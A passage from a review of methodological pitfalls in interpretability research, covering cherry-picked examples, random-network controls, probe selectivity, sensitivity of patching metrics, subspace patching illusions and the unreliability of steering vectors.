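Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns, so a clear pattern was not evidence that BERT uses a neuron to represent anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets in the study.

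"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives a largely geometric explanation for why the sentences furthest out in a direction can suggest a different meaning in each dataset. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences on one subject lie close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a shared subject. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences change with the dataset. The researchers did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, because the top texts from one can't show whether a meaning also holds in others.

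Selection also affects labels, which the bottom row of the table covers. At least one reader saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, though any pattern in them came only from the collection as a whole. People are good at finding something that ten sentences have in common. When several labels fit the texts, a researcher can also choose the one that fits a story they already have in mind. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before the experiments, which prevents researchers from adjusting the labels to fit the results but still lets them adjust the labels to fit the graph.

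### Testing a description on other texts

Researchers have since had a language model describe what the texts that activate a feature most strongly have in common, then tested the description on other texts. In the test, a language model uses only the description to predict which of the new texts activate the feature. If the description fits only the extreme cases, the predictions will be poor.

Descriptions written from the top texts score higher when some of the test texts are also top texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared scores on random texts alone with scores on a mixture of top and random texts. The random-only scores were significantly lower, although the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives.

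*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that few of its neurons are active at a time. The researchers drew 100 neurons at random, so they could not pick the best ones, and tested each neuron's description on ten unseen texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The descriptions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for an ordinary model of the same width and 56.5 percent, barely better than guessing, for a smaller ordinary model.

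Some selection remains even here. The researchers drew the ten active texts in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so weak activations were under-represented. Half of the test texts were also active ones, although a sparse neuron is inactive on most text. Suppose a description correctly classifies 87 percent of active texts and 87 percent of inactive ones, and the neuron is active on 1 percent of all texts. In 10,000 ordinary texts, the description would match 87 of the 100 active ones and 1,287 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only about 6 percent of the texts matching the description would activate the neuron. The score is a fair way to compare two models, but it doesn't show that you can use the description to predict when the neuron will be active.

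### What the same methods find in untrained networks

The 2 percent rate of convincing false stories used in the sums above was only a guess. Researchers can measure the rate by running the same method on something that cannot contain the mechanism and counting the convincing results.

In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested each small volume of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some tests came out positive by chance, as in a search of 100 prompts.

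*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research and adds a few. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activity. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and at no layer did the trained BERT do significantly better than the random ones. Their test is simple:

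p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means random networks rarely match the result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The same test would work for a circuit or a set of feature descriptions if the researcher can score each one.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders for copies of those models with randomised weights. The researchers had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at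 the larger sizes. When the researchers replaced every word with fresh noise, the scores fell to near chance. The interpretable features in the random models must therefore have come largely from regularities in the text, which random weights do not destroy.

On closer inspection, features from the random models mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. A description such as "the word Tuesday" can be accurate even for a random network. It misleads only if someone offers it as a sign of something the network learned, so a showcase of single-word features is weak evidence of learning.

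The study by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that even abstract features can be misleading examples. They kept the language model trained but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, and descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Among the best of 200 randomly chosen features, many seemed to represent a single abstract concept, including one described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Even when random numbers fixed what each feature responds to, about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, enough to fill a persuasive figure with the best of them.

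This result means that an impressive set of features is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own units. The features may still be meaningful, since they come from a trained model that may well represent kindness. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general. They also did not test transcoders, the kind of network used to make the Claude graphs, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often attribution graphs give false explanations.

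### Does showcasing steer the field?

The choice of examples may also affect which methods researchers develop. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works and judged the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They called for more benchmarks and more work on finding and fixing faults in real systems.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, has since spelled out the argument about cherry-picking. Casper argues that if researchers judge methods by their best results, they will work on improving those results, and the field will come to favour methods that do well in the best case over those that do well on average or in the worst case. Casper's example is the practice of generating images that strongly excite one neuron in an image-recognition network. The images in well-known papers are easy to describe, while typical ones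 from a deep layer of a similar network are much less clear. Casper accepts that good examples help readers build intuition, but objects when a paper rests its whole argument on them.

Olah and Jermyn reply that some patterns are so intricate that they remain convincing "even if they're cherry picked". The selection sum supports this when a pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident. If noise or an artefact would produce it once in a billion attempts, a search of 1,000 attempts has about a one in a million chance of producing it, so searching barely weakens the evidence. The two sides partly disagree about how often convincing patterns arise by accident. The rate is surely tiny for the weights between curve detectors, and Casper agrees that later work on those detectors left little room for doubt. But the random controls suggest that the rate can be high for feature descriptions.

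Even where the reply succeeds, it doesn't answer the worry about the direction of research. A method could reveal real structure in one network in fifty and be useless for the rest. Lindsey and colleagues argue instead that a method is best judged by its case studies, just as a microscope is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. This seems right for a tool of discovery, since a scientist can choose what to look at. Someone checking a model for faults before its release can't choose, because the fault may lie on a prompt where the method gives no insight. For that purpose, a success rate of a quarter matters more than the quality of the successes.

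### Detecting cherry-picking afterwards

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that selective reporting is very hard to detect by carefully checking the published work, even for an auditor with the code. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed a model's decision. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Both explanations are valid, but the second changes fewer facts about her, and the bank says it prefers explanations that change fewer facts.

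The researchers simulated this with a model trained on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. In the simulation, a provider generated ten explanations per person and claimed to report the best one by a stated criterion, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

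The auditor could find the deception in the first ten cases when the stated criterion was the overall distance between the original input and the changed one. When the criterion was the number of facts changed, the auditor found nothing in ten cases, because many explanations tied for best and the provider could always report an innocent one. After checking 100 cases, the auditor found eight in which a better explanation existed than the one reported.

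An auditor without the random seeds has to rely on averages, which turned out to help even less. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change anything and the other could not change the sensitive facts. Averaged over 500 people, the restricted run gave better explanations in 25 of the pairs, although one would expect the restriction to make them worse. This happened because the random choices in the procedure mattered as much as the restriction.

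Reproducing a result does not rule out selective reporting either. Hinns and colleagues point out that rerunning the stated procedure can confirm that it produces the published explanation, but can't reveal other runs that the provider made and left out. Similarly, another team with access to the model could rebuild the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt exactly and still not know how many other prompts the first team had abandoned. An honest researcher can report that number. Where honesty is in doubt, Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria and seeds before anyone sees the results.

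## What probing and patching scores measure

A researcher who reports one number for a whole dataset can't present only the clearest prompt. But a score with a name like "probe accuracy" or "faithfulness" may measure something other than the property in its name.

### What a probe can memorise

If a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activity with 97 percent accuracy, the model may have computed the parts of speech. But the activity also identifies each word, so the probe could instead have memorised during its own training that "table" is usually a noun.

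Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They kept the same words and the same 45 possible tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A language model has no reason to represent these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

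selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of the activity) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

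The three probes have similar accuracy, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

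Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is nothing like language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. In 2020, Voita and Titov instead measured how much data it takes to describe the labels given the activity, which also counts the effort of learning them. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, real and random tags at one layer gave similar accuracies of 97.5 and 91.9 percent, but the real tags took 85 kilobits to describe and the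 random ones took 470.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in the activity from one point in a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching from earlier points succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

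### Information the model does not use

A selective probe shows that information is available in the model's activity, but the model may not use it. In Merin's study of capitals, a probe could read the country at the last word, but replacing the country information there did not change the output.

Choosing the most accurate probe can lead a researcher away from what the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked for the direction that represents the person's birth year. To test a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's.

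| How they found the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Training on the result of the swap itself | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Lower is better in both columns, and the directions rank in opposite orders. The ordinary probe predicted the birth year most accurately, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model unchanged.

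The reason lies in how a probe sets its weights. If the activity is split into directions that vary without correlation, the weight on each one is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + penalty)

As an invented example, suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year, and doesn't use a second direction with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001. With no penalty, the probe's weights on the two are 0.25 and 1, so the unused direction dominates. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.01. Swapping along a direction made mostly of near-constant parts does almost nothing, because two people barely differ along it.

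Some of the gap in reading accuracy is ordinary overfitting, because the researchers trained and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts. The gap would have been smaller on new people.

But Emneby and colleagues found the same thing in a toy model for which they could list every possible input, so there was no unseen data on which a probe could fail. The ordinary probe again decoded the target best, but its error under intervention was about 100 times that of the penalised probe. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work.

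A probe can also mix features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model was told to label statements deceptively. They listed the sparse-autoencoder features that best matched the probe's direction and, separately, the features to which the model's choice of "True" or "False" was most sensitive. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

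When the researchers repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the gap was smaller, at 10.5 versus 5.9 percent. The shared features were also likely to do better because the researchers chose them partly for the model's sensitivity to them. Still, nobody could have identified those features from the probe's weights alone.

Many researchers now treat a good probe score as a reason to run an intervention. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes predicted almost perfectly whether an AI agent would ask a question or act. But on Qwen models, a predictor that used only the content of the prompt scored 0.93 to 0.99, so the paper bases its conclusions on the interventions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes scored at least 0.999 at every layer. Intervening on a single direction worked in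 Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither a single direction nor a larger set had a selective effect.

Sometimes the probe and the intervention agree. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), when the model replied "yes" or "no", adding a direction to its activations shifted its verdict on a candidate answer in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels, had almost no effect. This result is much better evidence than the probe score because the controls rule out that adding any direction would have changed the verdict.

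Interventions need checking too. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) scores them on whether they fully change the intended property and whether they leave other properties unchanged. But it does this with probes, which could have the same faults as any others.

### How the method changes a patching score

Patching avoids the main weakness of probing, but the size of the effect depends on what the researcher replaces the original activations with, how they measure the output, and how they normalize the result.

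*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same IOI circuit with different ways of disabling the rest of the model. The circuit had originally recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Replacing the activity outside the circuit with activity from another prompt, instead of an average, gave lower scores, as did disabling heads at every position in the sentence instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. Disabling connections instead of whole heads gave higher scores. Some combinations scored below zero, and others scored above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

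A circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. The original IOI study averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

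The choice of output measure can also change which component looks most important, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn. Here is an invented example with two prompts, in which the probability is that of the right name against the wrong one:

| Patched component | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Mean fall in logit difference | Mean fall in probability |
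|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 | 2 points |
| B | 6 → 6 | 1 → −1 | 1.0 | 23 points |

Component A matters more by logit difference and component B by probability. Only B changes an answer.

Two ways of patching a model can disagree about which connections belong in a circuit, even when researchers already know how the model works. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, so it seems to belong in the circuit. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so it seems not to belong. Three automated search methods had looked imperfect when researchers compared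 their results with the circuit found by zeroing. All three were perfect when Miller and colleagues adjusted them to score connections and compared their results with the circuit found by replacement.

Both answers are right, but the two methods measure different things. Setting activity to zero measures what the model needs for the whole task, including keeping track of positions. Replacing it with activity from a similar input measures only what the model needs to respond to the differences between the inputs.

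Speed introduces another source of error. Patching every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term:

effect ≈ slope × change + ½ × curvature × change²

If the first term is −2.0 and the second is +1.5, the quick estimate is −2.0 but the corrected one is −0.5. Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first, here 0.75, as a warning sign. When this ratio is near 1, the quick estimate may even have the wrong sign. They found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not the patched component. Correcting for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, which was worse than no correction. Their method reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

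### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers often test a single feature by patching along one direction in a component's activations and leaving the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. Now patch along a direction that mixes the first two units equally:

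1. Run the network on 1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
2. Run it on 5. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5).
3. Patch the first run from the second along the mixed direction. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch worked by using variation in a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one, but its output is what one would expect if the mixed direction carried the number.

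The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, where the original IOI study had found no significant contribution, and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8, which carries the position signal to the Name Mover heads.

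| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the full list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly helped the right answer. In the full list, the effect persisted in both tests. The illusion can easily arise in blocks like this one, because 3,072 internal values feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect the outputs. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

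In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that even the copying network's third unit, which plainly carries the signal, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. They calculate that the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8.

That calculation shortens what remains of the direction. Rescaling it to full length, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because in a network with a single output, all directions that affect the output become the same once their disconnected parts are removed. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this toy network. This supports the broader complaint of Wu and colleagues but doesn't show that the test fails in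 GPT-2.

They also argue that flipping 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing. They say a percentage fall in logit difference can mislead, since a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50 percent. This is true, but GPT-2 initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1, so a fall of 46.7 percent is a large change here. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together flip the answer.

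The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that a block could contain two representations that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that nearly every such block does. The dormant route is a real finding about what a network can be made to do, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 normally picks "Mary".

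Some later work tries to avoid the problem by not searching for large effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible and uses patching only to test them.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the table above, the sound direction in the full list lowered the logit difference by more than replacing the whole list did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how a part can have more effect than the whole. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, their effects approximately add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole moves the output by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. A training method that rewards large effects will pick out the part with an effect of 3 and leave out the part that opposes it.

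Patching a single direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole state that contains it. One experiment patched the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, as it read a film review. Replacing that whole state with the one from another review has exactly the same effect as switching the reviews, but patching a direction trained with the usual distributed alignment search (DAS) objective had 2.98 times that effect. Changing only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the whole state, removed most of the excess across the models tested.

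The usual objective can also find effects where the network seems to have none. In six small models, replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect at 4,630 locations. At 4,300 of these, DAS found a direction that changed the output, though usually only slightly. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the whole-state effect next to the learned one. They also recommend not treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a location where the whole-state effect is absent.

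Their check compares the sizes of effects. It would have caught the direction in GPT-2's layer-8 block, where replacing the whole block did not lower the logit difference. But two different routes can have effects of the same size, so the check would have missed the direction in the copying network, where the illusory patch and the whole-state patch both give 5.

### Are metrics worth the trouble?

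Olah and Jermyn think that problems like these are typical of a young field. They describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property, and then carefully measure it. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", after Richard Feynman's essay on work that has only the outward form of science. Error bars show how precisely a metric was measured, but not whether it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn also describe a mistake their own team made when it tried tanh regularisation, a change to how it trained sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising until people inspected the features and realised that the statistics were misleading.

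The criticism fits the ordinary birth-year probe well. One could measure the probe's error in reading birth years very precisely even if the direction it finds has no effect on the model's output.

Other researchers can also check a metric. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts on 29 tasks. They found that its code passed two sets of word positions in the wrong order, which affected 19 of the tasks. After the fix, some simpler methods scored nearly as high as whole-state patching on those tasks. They also re-ran a sentiment direction with a published score of 109.8 percent. Their own runs gave 114.7 percent, with an uncertainty range from 85.0 to 137.4, so the direction may not have beaten the whole state. Errors like these would be much harder to find in a hand-labelled diagram of one prompt.

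Metrics also let researchers compare a method with ordinary alternatives. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks give the rest of machine learning. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting or fine-tuning a model often steered it better than interpretability methods did, which researchers could not have learned from a collection of impressive steering examples.

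Olah and Jermyn's argument is strongest against metrics that nobody has tested for flaws, and they do not oppose measurement itself. In the studies above, tests using shuffled labels, random directions and networks with known programs each exposed or ruled out a weakness in a metric.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Even a sound metric may be consistent with more than one mechanism. A well-known dispute concerns small networks that learn to multiply elements of a group. For instance, a network might be given two ways of shuffling five objects and have to work out the result of doing one after the other. Such a network can answer almost perfectly, so we can't tell from its accuracy which method it uses.

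Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks sort the shuffles into subsets called cosets and combine information about which cosets each shuffle belongs to. Both papers passed peer review and had experimental support. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study later found that each was partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

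That study, by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025), described structure in the networks that both earlier accounts had missed. It also used a more demanding test than fit. The researchers turned an explanation into a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of answers right, without checking every pair of inputs. If the explanation leaves out something the network relies on, the proof can guarantee very little. Their own explanation gave strong guarantees for many, but not all, of the networks they trained. They could not get useful guarantees from the two earlier explanations alone.

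## How an average can misdescribe the inputs behind it

Suppose a researcher measures how much one component adds to the right answer's lead on each of many prompts, and the mean contribution is 1. Here are three (invented) populations of prompts that would give this result:

| Population | Contribution of the component | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on every prompt | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 on half of the prompts, 2 on the other half | 1 | 1 |
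| C | +2 on three quarters of the prompts, −2 on one quarter | 1 | 3 |

In population A, the component helps on every prompt. In B, it helps on half of the prompts, and the model doesn't use it on the rest. In C, it usually helps but pushes towards the wrong answer on one prompt in four. All three are consistent with the same mean, but a sentence like "the component contributes to the task" suggests A.

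Reporting the variance is the easiest check. A per-input effect has no sampling error, so any variance above zero means that the effect differs from one pair of inputs to another. Some of that variance may come from the prompt that supplied the replacement activity, which a researcher can check by patching activity from several other prompts into the same prompt. But different patterns of effects can have the same variance. If the component contributed 0 on three quarters of the prompts and 4 on the rest, the mean would be 1 and the variance 3, as in C, but the component would never do any harm.

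A histogram would show that difference, but it can hide groups that overlap. If each half of B had a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1 or more, the two humps would merge into one.

Comparing subgroup means works even when the groups overlap, if the researcher splits the prompts by the right property. Suppose the zeros in B are all ABBA prompts and the twos are all BABA prompts. Splitting by name order gives means of 0 and 2, but splitting by the place the characters visit gives means of about 1 in every group, which makes B look like A.

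### A feature for half of the task

Daniel Tan described a case like B in an informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*. He and Jacob Drori had found a sparse-autoencoder feature in GPT-2's attention output that seemed quite important for the IOI task, and intervening on it across the whole dataset supported this. When they looked at where the feature was active, they found it was involved only in BABA prompts.

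Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so the ABBA prompts could only have diluted the average. Tan's general point is that if an intervention works on one dataset and does nothing on another, the mean for the combined dataset can still be positive. Tan also described a steering vector for belief in gun rights. As its strength increased, the average result improved smoothly, but the results for a significant fraction of the individual questions moved the opposite way.

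In reply to a comment, Tan recommended reporting the variance alongside the mean and, if a researcher already suspects a cause, measuring how much of the variance it explains. Tan also warned against trying one split of the data after another, which amounts to p-hacking (running tests until one comes out significant).

A researcher who finds a subgroup by accident can still test it on new prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had not planned to compare the objects in their IOI sentences, but noticed during the analysis that most failures involved "the keys". The failure rate for each of the other seven objects was at most 16.2 percent, so the overall accuracy described none of the objects well. They then generated prompts from four more random seeds, and the failure rate on "the keys" stayed at or above 75 percent.

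Their explanation did not hold up as well. The "cryptographic keys" feature was the strongest correlate of failure only in the original set of prompts, and removing it from the model's activity did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. The split by object had identified which prompts the model fails on, but not why. Across all 300 prompts, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. Without the keys prompts, only 5 did, partly because just 19 failures remained to compare.

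### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

The gun-rights example came from a larger study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Tan, Chanin and colleagues built steering vectors from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activity at that answer and at the other.

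Earlier studies had mostly reported the average change in behaviour. Tan and colleagues measured the change on each question, for 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They built each steering vector from 40 percent of a dataset, used 10 percent to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining half. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the logit difference between the two answers at each strength, and fitted a line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

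The slope of the average line equals the average of the individual slopes, so a dataset can have a sizeable positive slope even when many of its questions have negative ones. Negative slopes were common, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. Datasets where steering worked well tended to have a single cluster of slopes, though still a wide one. Datasets where it worked badly more often had two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative.

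Part of the explanation was that the answers had labels such as "A" and "B", and the vectors often worked better when the intended answer had a particular label. Suppose a vector pushes towards the behaviour with a slope of 1 and towards the letter B with a slope of 3. The total slope is 4 on questions where B is the intended answer and −2 where A is. If there are equal numbers of each, the mean is 1, which is the correct figure for the behaviour, but the vector has a larger effect on the choice of letter.

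Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels to prevent this, but the bias still appeared and favoured different labels in different datasets. The labels explained much of the variance in some datasets, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

Later studies found the same unreliability. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors, on 36 datasets and the same Llama model. All seven had a positive average effect, but about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent by dataset. None of the seven clearly outperformed the others, so better wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

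Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces the failures to the averaging that produces the vector. If two differences are equally long and point in opposite directions, their mean is zero. One can measure this cancellation with a ratio:

cancellation ratio = average length of the individual differences / length of their mean

The ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it rises as their directions diverge. It was near 2 for the datasets whose vectors steered best and above 4 for those whose vectors steered worst. The individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, so the weak vectors came from averaging differences whose directions varied. But a high ratio doesn't show that the model represents a behaviour in several ways, because each difference also contains content specific to its question, which averaging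 is meant to remove.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested a related measure on newer models, dividing the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two groups of answers. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector steered, so a researcher can roughly predict from the training data which vectors will steer poorly. But Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steering by the slope of the dataset average, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that few questions move the wrong way.

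Steering is also unreliable when models write freely instead of choosing between two answers. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A response succeeded if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Across all the steering strengths they tried, 11 to 23 percent of responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering left the concept out, and strong steering made the text incoherent. The strengths that worked in between varied greatly by concept and less by prompt, so the average at any single strength can combine cases that needed more steering with cases that needed less.

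In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths did not work on about a quarter of prompts. Very strong steering almost always shifted the logit difference for these prompts, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

An average over one model's inputs may also not hold for other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, while the original studies had used only a handful. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

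One possible remedy is to stop using a single average. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the activity for good and bad answers into clusters, pairs each bad cluster with a good one, and computes a separate direction for each pair. At run time, the method picks the direction that best fits the input. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this improved a combined score for truth and informativeness by 9.9 percent on average over the best method that uses the same operation for every input. *IDEEA* presents this as evidence that activity encoding one concept occupies several distinct regions. That seems plausible, but the method also has an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters, and better steering doesn't show that the model computes anything differently in each region.

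### The worst cases of three published circuits

A circuit's faithfulness is usually an average too. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked instead for the inputs on which a circuit behaves least like the full model. They tested three published circuits:

- The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
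- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, which names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

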